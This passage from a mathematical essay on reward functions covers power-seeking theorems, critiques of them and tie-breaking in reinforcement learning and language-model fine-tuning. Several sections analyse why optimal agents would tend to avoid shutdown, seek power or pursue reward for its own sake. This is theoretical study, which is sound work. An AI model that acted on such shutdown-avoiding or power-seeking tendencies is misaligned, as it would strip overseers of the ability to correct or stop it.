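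In the next example, an agent maximises a reward that depends only on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. The agent can reach far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying, because outside it can collect more items and see other rooms. The majority in favour of leaving is at least the number of screens it can reach by leaving divided by the number it can reach by staying, rounded down.

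For a reinforcement learning algorithm, the result depends on how well it explores. The 2015 algorithm DQN doesn't learn to leave the first room, so permuting the reward can't make it leave. Another algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms and receive a different positive reward for each kind of item it holds at the end. The first room contains a key, and the others also offer a sword. If the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values makes the agent leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally easier to retarget, and so have stronger tendencies of this kind.

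### Which states count as different?

The size of a majority depends on how finely the model distinguishes states. If Pac-Man's two fruit endings are merged into a single state called "alive", survival is optimal for only half of each orbit. If death is instead split into five states that the player can choose among, death is optimal for five sevenths of the permutations of seven different rewards.

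*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) turns this into an objection. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state in the environment with two rooms by "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Only harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep, happen there. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, so most rewards favour entering it. Thorstad sees a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, adding it to their environment solves the problem of shutdown avoidance. If they would instead treat its states as nearly equivalent, counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the original argument about shutdown fails too.

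One reply is that the number of states depends on the environment and on what engineers let the agent observe and do, not on the theorist's choice. Whether an agent can distinguish five shutdown states is therefore a factual question. This answers the charge that the model is arbitrary, but it doesn't make all permutations equally plausible. If a reward gives every state in Dreamland the same value, Dreamland is worth no more than a single shutdown state with that value. Such rewards form a lower-dimensional subspace, and most permutations of the states take a reward out of it.

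A log of past actions has a similar effect. Suppose an agent takes ten actions, with two choices each time, and the state records the whole sequence. Each first action then leads to 512 final states, and swapping the two sets of final states is an exact symmetry. Neither first action has a majority, even if one of them switches off a robot so that later actions change nothing except the log. The majority against shutdown returns only if we restrict the rewards to those that ignore the log, which form a null set among all rewards on the larger set of states.

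Thorstad also objects that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent that values shutdown at 3 and no other state above 2 will shut down, regardless of how it would behave with permuted values. At most, the permutations describe other agents that training might have produced instead. The averaging argument above shows that this reading requires a probability distribution over rewards that treats all states alike. Tarsney defends such symmetry as a way to represent ignorance of an agent's goals, but acknowledges that in many choices the options can't be ranked by power unless we know something about those goals.

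Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to write a good reward, but argue that it may still be hard to specify the members of an orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the tendency to avoid shutdown extends to accumulating resources at the expense of others. Thorstad argues that this conjecture needs much more support, because an agent whose goals were to save whales or benefit humanity could put itself in the best position to achieve them without disempowering anyone.

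## Near ties and the rewards that designers write

The uniqueness theorem puts no lower limit on the gap between the best policy and the next best. It also concerns rewards drawn from a distribution with a density, and people rarely choose rewards that way.

### How common near ties are

Take the three-number example at $\gamma=0.9$, with $a$, $b$ and $c$ independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. An exact tie has probability zero. For a near tie, $a$ must fall within $\varepsilon$ of $0.1b+0.9c$, which means in an interval of length $2\varepsilon$, less any part of the interval that sticks out beyond 0 or 1. Averaging over $b$ and $c$ gives, for $\varepsilon\le 0.1$,

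$$\Pr(|g|<\varepsilon)=2\varepsilon-\frac{\varepsilon^3}{0.27}.$$

The normalised gap is therefore below 0.01 for just under 2% of rewards.

Larger MDPs have more places where a near tie can occur. Suppose there are ten states with four actions each, the actions don't affect the next state, and all 40 rewards are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. The best of four uniform draws exceeds the second best by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^4$, so the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ in all ten states with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{40}$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is about 67%, so about a third of these reward functions have a near tie in at least one state, even though exact ties have probability zero.

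### Policies that are nearly optimal

Turner extends some of the power-seeking results to nearly optimal agents. He attaches rewards to states and calls a policy $\varepsilon$-optimal if, from every state, the expected value of the next state is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, after multiplying values by $1-\gamma$. That factor turns a discounted total into an average reward per step, so $\varepsilon$ has the same units as the reward.

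The Pac-Man example shows how the comparison changes. Suppose the rewards for death, cherry and apple are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, and only the final state counts.

| $\varepsilon$ | Death is $\varepsilon$-optimal | Survival is $\varepsilon$-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 0.01 | 34.3% | 67.7% |
| 0.1 | 43.3% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 | 79.2% | 95.8% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the two probabilities add up to 119%, because both choices are $\varepsilon$-optimal for 19% of rewards. For those rewards, we can't predict the agent's choice just from knowing that it is $\varepsilon$-optimal.

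Turner proves in general that these probabilities never fall as $\varepsilon$ increases, and that every policy is $L$-optimal if all rewards lie in an interval of length $L$. He also proves that, for discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, the probabilities tend to their values for exact optimality as $\varepsilon$ tends to 0. So if one set of options is more than $k$ times as likely to be optimal as another, it is also more than $k$ times as likely to be $\varepsilon$-optimal when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. In the table, survival is more than 1.9 times as likely as death at $\varepsilon=0.01$ but not at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The proof is a limit argument and gives no general bound on how small $\varepsilon$ must be. Turner remarks that it may have to be extremely small, and that the results therefore don't seem very interesting in practice.

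His result about power is more concrete. If the agent follows an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy for each reward, its average value from any state is at most $\varepsilon$ below that state's power. In the environment with two rooms, the power of an inner state in the right room exceeds that of shutdown by 1/6, so the agent's average value is still higher from that inner state than from shutdown for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/6.

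### Time to settle on a policy

Small gaps also slow down algorithms that look for the best policy. Value iteration, for example, repeats the update from the existence proof, often starting from a guess of zero for $Q^*$. Each update gives a greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate in each state.

Consider the reward $(0.9-\delta,\,0,\,1)$ at $\gamma=0.9$, for which going is better by a normalised gap of $\delta$. After $n$ updates from zero, the estimates are the best returns over $n$ steps. Staying pays immediately and going pays only later, so staying looks better at first. The estimate for going overtakes it once

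$$0.9^n<\frac{10\delta}{1+10\delta}.$$

Lee bounds the number of updates needed before the greedy policy is optimal in any finite discounted MDP. The policy is optimal once the error in the estimates is less than half the gap $\Delta$ between the best action and the best non-optimal one. Each update multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, so the number needed is at most about $\log(2E/\Delta)/(-\log\gamma)$, where $E$ is the initial error.

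| $\delta$ | Updates needed | Lee's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23 | 73 |
| 0.001 | 44 | 94 |
| 0.000001 | 110 | 160 |

Making the gap ten times smaller adds only about 22 updates. But the gap can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed number of updates works for almost every reward.

Feinberg and Huang (2013), in *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming*, turn this into a result about computational complexity. In their example, the agent can take a lump sum and stop, or move to a state that pays 1 per step forever. The lump sum is worth $1-e^{-M}$ times as much as the stream of payments, and value iteration needs more than $M/(-\ln\gamma)$ updates before it selects the stream. Since $M$ can be arbitrarily large, Feinberg and Huang can add lump sums ever closer to a tie and make the number of updates grow exponentially with the number of actions,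 or as fast as they like. Policy iteration doesn't have this problem, because Yinyu Ye had proved in 2011 that, for a fixed discount factor, its running time is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions.

These delays matter little if a nearly optimal policy is enough. An agent that stays forever under the reward $(0.899,0,1)$ earns 8.99 instead of 9. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) shows that value iteration does have a polynomial bound of this kind for finding a nearly optimal policy.

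Exact ties cause no delay, because $\Delta$ excludes actions that tie for best. At $\delta=0$ both policies are optimal, so the greedy policy is optimal from the start. It always chooses to stay, since the estimate for staying remains higher by $0.9^n$. The starting guess determines which optimal policy the algorithm returns.

Lee also shows that the greedy policy can settle faster than the factor of $\gamma$ suggests. Adding the same constant to every estimate doesn't change which action is greedy, so only the other components of the error matter, and these may shrink faster. They don't in the three-number example, because under the policy of staying the agent never leaves its starting state, so an error in the relative value of the two states shrinks only by a factor of $\gamma$ per update.

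### Rewards with few distinct values

Designers tend to use round numbers, which can produce exact ties. The next table compares the eight rewards whose entries are 0 or 1 with the 1,331 whose entries are multiples of 0.1 between 0 and 1. A tie on average reward requires only $a=c$.

| Criterion | Ties among 8 rewards | Ties among 1,331 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=0.5$ | 2 (25%) | 61 (4.6%) |
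| $\gamma=0.9$ | 2 (25%) | 13 (1.0%) |
| $\gamma=0.99$ | 2 (25%) | 11 (0.8%) |
| Average reward | 4 (50%) | 121 (9.1%) |

A computer that stores each number in 64 bits can represent at most $2^{64}$ numbers, so the rewards it can store for a finite MDP form a finite set, which is null and nowhere dense. The set of all rational rewards is countable, so it is still null and meagre. A theorem about almost all rewards could therefore fail for every reward on every computer. The uniqueness theorem does hold at most points of a fine grid, because its exceptions lie on particular hyperplanes that most grid points miss. We learn this by counting grid points, since it doesn't follow from the tie set being null.

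Rounding can also break ties. The reward $(0.1,1,0)$ gives an exact tie at $\gamma=0.9$, but in standard double-precision arithmetic $1-0.9$ evaluates to slightly less than 0.1, so the computed gap is about $3\times10^{-17}$ in favour of staying.

Sparse rewards produce far more ties than round numbers alone. Designers of maze tasks commonly give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. An empty 10-by-10 grid has 48,620 shortest paths between opposite corners, and they tie at every discount factor because discounting can't separate paths of the same length. Almost any small change to the rewards of individual cells would break these ties, but designers leave them in because they don't care which path the agent takes.

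Symmetry has a similar effect. When an agent is in the middle of a corridor with equal rewards at the two ends, reflecting the corridor turns each optimal policy into another optimal policy. So if going left is optimal, going right is too. The rewards with this symmetry form a lower-dimensional subspace, which has measure zero in the space of all rewards, but small changes within that subspace don't break the tie.

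Pass-or-fail rewards make ties likely because they take only two values. Suppose a question has ten possible answers and a checker marks each one right or wrong. Of the 1,024 possible ways to mark them, only the ten with exactly one right answer have a unique best answer. The other markings, more than 99% of the total, produce ties for best, although they all belong to the negligible set of exceptions that the uniqueness theorem allows.

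### When no allowed reward breaks the tie

Ties matter when someone sets a reward to influence another agent. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies a "leader" who can add rewards in certain states, up to a fixed budget, and a "follower" who then maximises the total. One application is computer security, where a defender plants decoys to lure an attacker away from real targets.

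In one of their examples, the follower crosses a small grid towards one of two targets, worth 3 and 2, with no discounting. The leader has a budget of 1 for placing a decoy reward on the way to the second target, and gains 1 if the follower passes through it. If the leader uses the whole budget, both routes are worth 3, so the leader gains either 1 or 0, depending on how the follower breaks the tie. The usual remedy is to perturb the reward slightly until the desired response is strictly best, but here that would require a decoy worth more than 1, which exceeds the budget. With a budget of 1.1, the leader could set the decoy at 1.05, making the route through it strictly best.

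Removing one obstacle from the grid creates a tie that the leader cannot break. Each target now has two equally good routes, and both routes to the second target pass through the decoy. The leader controls a single number, and whatever its value, the two routes to the same target have equal value, so the follower never has a unique best response. Every reward the leader can choose therefore has more than one optimal policy, even though almost every reward in the full space has only one.

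These permanent ties don't hurt the leader, who gains the same from either route. Wu and colleagues therefore look for a reward in the interior of the region where a response that is ideal for the leader is also best for the follower, rather than a reward that makes the best response unique. All the follower's best responses are then equally good for the leader, and this remains true if the leader's model of the follower's reward is off by less than the distance to the edge of the region. Such a reward exists whenever the leader can get the best result without using up the budget.

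A nearly tied alternative is still a risk if the follower is soft-optimal. Wu and colleagues prove that, with a bonus for randomness of weight $\tau$, the leader keeps at least a fraction

$$1-\frac{2\tau\log|\mathcal A|}{b(1-\gamma)}$$

of the ideal payoff, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $b$ is the difference in value, for the follower, between the best deterministic policies and the next best. Suppose the leader in the three-number example gains 1 for every step the agent spends in state 0. For the reward $(1,0,1)$ at $\gamma=0.9$, $b$ is 1, and $\tau=0.01$ guarantees the leader 86% of the maximum. If $b$ were ten times smaller, the formula would guarantee nothing.

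Rewards that are weighted sums of a few features are another restricted family. The value of a policy is then the dot product of the weights with the policy's expected discounted feature totals. For almost every choice of weights, only one vector of totals is optimal, but any number of policies may share it. In the three-number example, if a designer gives a reward of $w_1$ for each step of work and $w_2$ for each move, and staying counts as work in both states, the reward is $(w_1,w_2,w_1)$. The normalised gap is $(1-\gamma)(w_1-w_2)$, so with discounting, staying and moving tie only if $w_1=w_2$. Under the average-reward criterion, they tie for every choice of weights.

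The counting arguments about power also change in such families, because permuting the states may turn a reward built from features into one that no weights can produce. Turner shows that the arguments still hold if permuting the outcomes has the same effect on the feature totals as permuting the features.

### How a discount chooses among correct answers

Pass-or-fail rewards are now standard for training language models to solve mathematics and programming problems. A program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues describe this as an MDP in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and only the action that ends the response can earn a reward. Without discounting, the value of a policy is its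 probability of answering correctly, so two equally accurate policies tie even if one writes ten times as much.

A discount factor below 1 makes an early correct answer worth more than a late one. Let $p$ be a policy's probability of success, $L$ the average number of steps in its successful runs, and $H$ the maximum number of steps. Ayoub and colleagues show that the discounted value is

$$p\,\big(1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\big)$$

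up to an error of at most $\tfrac12(H-1)(H-2)(1-\gamma)^2$. When $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, differences in $p$ outweigh everything else, and $L$ matters only between policies with the same $p$. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest possible accuracy and, among the most accurate policies, the shortest successful runs. They prove that such policies exist if the set of available policies is finite.

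If $\gamma$ is too low, the discount does more than break ties. The following values come from filling in some numbers in one of their examples, which has three available policies.

| $\gamma$ | Always right, 3.2 steps on average | Always right, 3.8 steps on average | Right 90% of the time, 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.893 | 0.866 | 0.855 |
| 0.9 | 0.794 | 0.745 | 0.81 |

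When the discount factor is below about 0.915, the quick, less reliable policy is best. With real responses, the discount factor has to be much closer to 1 to favour the more accurate policy, since at $\gamma=0.999$ a correct answer that takes 1,000 tokens is worth only about 0.37. It has to be closer still in a near tie, where a short policy is only slightly less accurate than a long one. One discount factor can be close enough to 1 for every problem in a finite set, but no single discount factor is close enough for almost all rewards.

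Ayoub and colleagues tested the idea on four language models. They discounted only the reward for a correct answer and counted only reasoning tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average length of Qwen2.5 7B's responses fell from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy went from 91.06% to 91.07%. On the harder MATH problems, the average fell from 491 tokens to 385, and accuracy fell from 64.8% to 64.6%. Phi-4's answers to olympiad problems became a third shorter, and its accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

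The accuracies are equal partly because of how they chose the discount. For each model they tried several values, kept those that matched the undiscounted accuracy in training, and reported the one with the shortest responses. The experiments still show that such values exist, and that the undiscounted models wrote many unnecessary tokens. In another test on a smaller model, stronger discounts gave shorter answers but could reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts.

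### Which tied solution training selects

Correct answers of the same length still tie, and most training doesn't discount at all. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that with a pass-or-fail reward, any way of distributing probability over the correct answers is optimal, so always giving the same correct answer scores the same as varying among all of them.

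Many training methods add a penalty that breaks this tie. They subtract $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the base model, the model before this training. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, the best policy is then

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

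where $\pi_0(y)$ is the base model's probability of response $y$. Two responses with equal reward have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, so they keep the odds they had in the base model.

Dymetman illustrates this with five possible answers. The base model gives the three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and gives each of the two wrong ones 0.25. With $\beta=0.2$, the best policy is right 99.3% of the time. As $\beta$ tends to 0, it approaches the base model conditioned on being correct, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. This limit is the closest to the base model in KL divergence of all the policies that are always right. At $\beta=0$ the objective is flat again, and all of those policies score equally.

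The argument requires exactly equal rewards. If two answers differ in reward by $\Delta$, the penalty multiplies their odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. A difference of 0.01 changes the odds by about 10% when $\beta=0.1$, but by a factor of 22,000 when $\beta=0.001$. Near ties and exact ties therefore lead to very different policies under a weak penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that reversing the direction of the KL divergence doesn't prevent this. If one strategy earns at least $\Delta$ more than every other and has probability $q$ in the base model, the others have a combined probability of at most $\beta(1-q)/\Delta$. This bound is 5% when $q=1/2$, $\Delta=0.01$ and $\beta=0.001$.

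A real model may also be unable to represent the ideal policy. Suppose training can reach only two policies in Dymetman's example. One is right 93% of the time and stays close to the base model's mixture of correct answers. The other is right 98% of the time but gives one particular answer 88% of the time. The first scores higher on the penalised objective when $\beta$ is above about 0.064, and the second when it is below. Reducing $\beta$ to gain accuracy can therefore make the model give the same answer most of the time, even though the ideal policy becomes no less varied.

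Without any penalty, the outcome depends on how the algorithm moves through the set of policies. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of sampled responses that earn high rewards, are biased toward policies near the starting point. It proves that, under some regularity conditions, they converge to the optimal policy closest to the base model in KL divergence, among those the model can represent. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports supporting experiments where the distance a model had moved from its starting point closely predicted how much it forgot about earlier tasks ($R^2=0.96$). This is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the base model than that the correct answers keep their exact odds.

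*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It attributes the loss of variety to maximising expected reward and says a KL penalty can only counteract this effect.

A small calculation shows how both can be right. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, one wrong answer has probability 0.4, and the probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$, as in a language model's output layer. Gradient ascent on expected reward raises each correct answer's $\theta_i$ in proportion to its current probability, so the odds between the two correct answers grow. When the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 1%, the correct answers have about 88% and 11%, and the odds between them have risen from 2:1 to 8:1. If training continues forever, the odds grow without limit. A different algorithm multiplies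 each probability by $e^{\eta R}$ at every step, for some fixed $\eta>0$, and then normalises. It keeps the odds at 2:1 and converges to the same policy as a vanishing KL penalty. Both algorithms maximise the same reward, and both bring the probability of a correct answer towards one.

Results in practice look more like those of the first algorithm. Dymetman cites several studies in which training on pass-or-fail rewards raised the chance that a single attempt is right but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts is right, sometimes to below the base model's level. The base model conditioned on being correct would never do worse than the base model on the second measure. As a remedy, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome, so that rare correct answers count for more.

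### "Almost no tasks" and the space they belong to

These theorems make claims about "almost all" reward functions, so they assume that the designer has already written the goal as a reward function. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask whether a reward function can express the goal at all. They conclude that "almost no tasks" in three natural classes can be expressed by a single reward that depends only on the current state and action.

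Whether a reward function can express every task depends on what counts as a task. If a task is a deterministic policy that the agent should follow, some reward function can always express it. Skalse and Abate instead define a task as a ranking of all policies, because training rarely finds the best policy and the reward must also compare the policies that training does find.

The first class consists of tasks with several objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards does so. This excludes most of the usual ways of combining objectives, including the lexicographic rule, which uses a second reward only to break ties in the first. Adding a small enough multiple of the second reward to the first gives the right optimal policies, but it doesn't rank all the other policies correctly.

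The phrase "almost no" is informal, because the paper's main text defines no measure or topology on the set of tasks. The paper gives exact conditions for each rule and describes the exceptions as degenerate. If we draw the rewards at random, those exceptions are negligible for some rules but not for others.

For the lexicographic rule with two rewards, the exceptions are the pairs in which one reward gives all policies the same value, or the two rewards rank all policies in the same or exactly opposite order. In the one-state MDP with three actions, the rewards in such a pair must be parallel after subtracting the mean from each, so these pairs form a null, nowhere dense set. In the three-number example, however, every pair is an exception, because there is only one choice to make, and two rewards that aren't ties must either agree or disagree on it.

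Another rule ranks policies by whichever of two rewards gives them the lower value. A single reward can express this rule if one of the two never exceeds the other under any policy. With three actions and rewards drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, one reward is lower than the other for all three actions with probability 1/4. The reward pairs that allow this contain an open ball, so they are neither null nor meagre. The same is true for a rule that maximises one reward subject to a minimum level of another, since there may be no policy that meets the minimum, or every policy may meet it. For these two rules, the claim that a single reward can express "almost no tasks" is therefore false in both technical senses if the rewards vary.

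The claim becomes true in Baire's sense if we fix the rewards and vary the rule. Suppose the rule is a continuous function $U$ that scores each policy by its values under two rewards, and that the possible pairs of values fill a region of the plane. A single reward gives the same ranking only if $U$ is an increasing function of some weighted sum, and such a function can't be higher at the centre of a small disc than everywhere on its edge. Adding a tiny bump to any $U$ makes it higher in this way on some disc, and the same is true of every function close enough to the new one. The rules that a single reward can express are therefore nowhere dense among continuous rules, if we measure the distance between two rules by the largest difference in their scores.

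The second class covers aversion to risk. An agent might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, and economists model this by applying a concave function to the return. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two rewards rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. No new reward can therefore turn an agent's return into one of the standard risk-averse utilities, unless the original reward is trivial. This holds for every nontrivial reward, not just almost every one, but the theorem includes sequences that a particular environment makes impossible. In a tree-shaped environment where the agent earns nothing after reaching a leaf, a new reward can make the return equal any function of the original return.

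Tasks in the third class depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. An example is the instruction to remain able to return to the starting state. Skalse and Abate call these tasks modal and prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward gives the right ranking. No single ordinary reward does so across all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. In the three-number example, a large penalty for going enforces the instruction, because the agent can't come back from state 1. In the version with a "return" action, going is harmless, so the same penalty forbids something the instruction allows.

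## What the theorems imply about the goals of trained agents

A theorem about almost all reward functions has consequences for a trained agent only if we add premises about the agent. The simplest argument of this kind has three:

1. The trained agent acts optimally for some reward.
2. That reward is a random draw from a distribution with a density.
3. Almost all rewards have some property $G$.

It follows that the agent's reward has property $G$ with probability one. The argument is valid because a density gives every null set probability zero. Theorems from the earlier sections can serve as the third premise. The optimality and density premises are doubtful, and the conclusion may also be less informative than it looks.

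### Three properties to try

Let $G$ be the property of having exactly one optimal policy. The conclusion is then that the agent never randomises and that a small enough change to its reward would leave its behaviour the same, but we learn nothing about which policy it follows. In the three-number example, the argument rules out $g=0$, but $g$ could still be positive or negative.

Now let $G$ be agreement between Blackwell and average optimality about long-run behaviour. This would let us apply theorems about average-optimal agents, such as the one on shutdown, to a Blackwell-optimal agent. But the optimality premise must then be that the agent is Blackwell-optimal, which training with a fixed discount factor doesn't guarantee. In the three-number example, an agent that is optimal for $\gamma=0.99$ has a small but positive chance of the wrong long-run behaviour, and the size of that chance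 depends on the reward distribution.

Finally, let $G$ be the property that behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and scale. For exactly optimal agents, the third premise is false in any MDP with more than one choice to make, because almost every reward shares its optimal policy with an open cone of others. For soft-optimal agents, behaviour determines every reward up to shaping, so the density premise isn't needed. The theorems about two environments do need "almost all", but they require the environments to be drawn at random, and engineers don't choose their tests that way.

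### What the optimality premise excludes

Without further restrictions, assuming that an agent is optimal for some reward function rules out no policies, since every policy is optimal for a constant reward. Requiring the policy to be the only optimal one still allows every deterministic policy, because the reward can be 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for every other action. For example, an agent that walks in circles is optimal for a reward function that rewards walking in circles.

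The premise rules out more behavior if we restrict the rewards. In the environment with two rooms, where rewards belong to states, Turner and colleagues point out that alternating between the two inner states of the right room is never uniquely optimal. It is optimal only if both states have the same reward, because otherwise the agent would do better to stay in the one with the higher reward. Such a tie has probability zero if the state rewards are drawn from a density, so an agent that alternated forever would show that the optimality and density premises can't both be true.

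The premises, taken literally, also fail for most neural networks. The last layer of a language model turns scores into probabilities that are all positive, and many other policy networks do the same. Such a policy is optimal only if the reward is pure shaping, and those rewards have probability zero under a density. We can therefore apply the argument only to a modified policy, such as one that always takes the most probable action.

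Part of the uniqueness theorem still holds under the more realistic premise that the agent's policy is the best its network can represent. If the visit distributions that the network can produce form a compact set, then almost every reward has exactly one best visit distribution in that set, by the same argument used for memoryless policies in POMDPs. However, the policy that produces it may randomise, and training may fail to find it.

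### The training reward and the agent's goal

Even an agent that behaves optimally throughout its training may have a goal that differs from the reward its designers used. Turner and colleagues assume that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. They note in a footnote that this assumption is sometimes roughly true, as in chess with a reward for winning, and sometimes false.

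The footnote summarises an argument Turner made in 2022. In policy gradient methods, the reward determines how each update changes the network's weights. The updates make rewarded behaviour more likely, but they don't ensure that the network will maximise reward in situations unlike those in training. For example, if the target in every training maze is also the only red object, training favours agents that go to red objects as strongly as it favours agents that go to the target.

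Turner now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model will pursue reward for its own sake, because a language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, and training could reinforce reasoning about it. He still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a model that pursues reward for its own sake.

The optimality premise can still hold, since it requires only that the agent be optimal for some reward. But then knowing the training reward isn't enough to know which reward that is. Turner and Tadepalli avoid this problem by treating retargetability as a property of the training process. Their permutations act on whatever inputs the designers give that process, so trained agents need not be even approximately optimal for the training reward. This approach requires showing that a given training process is retargetable.

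### A random goal among those that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the power-seeking results to trained agents. They divide the states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in the training states is optimal. They assume that training gives the agent a goal drawn uniformly from this set.

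One example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. A reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end both fit the training data. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The theorem concerns a new state in which the agent can either shut down or carry on. Rewards belong to states and are never negative, and the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. Suppose the agent can also reach a state to which it can keep returning, and let $V$ be the expected discounted number of visits it can make there. If the discount factor is high enough, $V$ exceeds 1. The proof then swaps two rewards:

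1. If shutting down is optimal, its reward $r_{\text{off}}$ is at least $V$ times the reward $r$ of the other state, so $r_{\text{off}}>r$.
2. After the swap, the other state is worth $V r_{\text{off}}$ and shutdown is worth only $r$, so carrying on is better.

This fails only if shutdown and all the states used for swapping have reward zero, which happens only on a null set of reward functions. With $n$ such states there are $n$ different swaps, so the agent avoids shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals.

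The probability that shutdown is best depends heavily on the assumed sign of the rewards. Suppose the agent can shut down or move to one of three states and stay there forever, all four rewards are independent and uniform, and $\gamma=0.9$. The next table gives this probability.

| Range of rewards | Shutdown pays once | Shutdown pays at every later step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.025% | 25% |
| −1 to 1 | 12.6% | 25% |
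| −1 to 0 | 86% | 25% |

If shutdown gives a reward only once, it cuts off the rewards the agent would otherwise keep receiving. Shutdown is then almost always bad for the agent when rewards are positive and usually good when they are negative. Krakovna and Kramar list nonnegative rewards among their simplifying assumptions, along with a high discount factor, finite sets of states and actions, and a new situation from which the agent can't return to any training state.

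The proof needs one more condition. Krakovna and Kramar argue that permuting rewards among the new states keeps a goal compatible with training, because those rewards don't affect what the agent received in training. But they can affect whether its behaviour was optimal. Suppose that in training the agent always stayed in a state with a reward of 0.6 per step, and never tried a door that leads to the new state. Beyond the door it can shut down for a single reward of 0.9 or stay forever in a room with a reward of 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, staying in the training state has a value of 6 and going through the door has a value of about 1.3. If we swap the two rewards beyond the door, the value of going through it rises to about 7.9. An optimal agent would then have gone through the door in training, so the swapped goal is incompatible with the training data. This problem doesn't arise if no action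 in a training state leads to the new states, for example if the new situation is a separate level of a game.

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines this theorem alongside those of Turner and colleagues. The objection that permuted rewards don't motivate the agent is weaker against this theorem, because Krakovna and Kramar specify a probability distribution over the goals that training might produce. The remaining question is whether real training resembles a uniform draw, which they leave to future work, along with whether agents learn goals at all.

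The density premise is more robust to observing the agent than the uniform draw is. If our beliefs about an agent's reward have a density, conditioning on behaviour that had positive probability can't give positive probability to a null set, so every genericity result still holds afterwards. A property that only a majority of rewards have may become unlikely, because the observed behaviour may be more probable under the rewards that lack it.

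### Fine-tuning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to fine-tune a language model on human preferences, first trains a network called a reward model to score a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. It then trains the language model to maximise the expected score $r(x,y)$ minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the language model before this stage.

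With the penalty, every reward has exactly one optimal policy, without exceptions. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. It starts from the formula already given for pass-or-fail rewards, now written for each prompt:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt gives

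$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest when $\pi=\pi_r$ and nowhere else.

The optimal policy also randomises whenever the reference model does, since $e^{r/\beta}$ is never zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the optimum can't collapse to a deterministic policy if the reference model gives every action positive probability. With such a reference model, every reward has a unique stochastic optimal policy under the penalty, whereas almost every reward has a unique deterministic one without it.

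*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) solves the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

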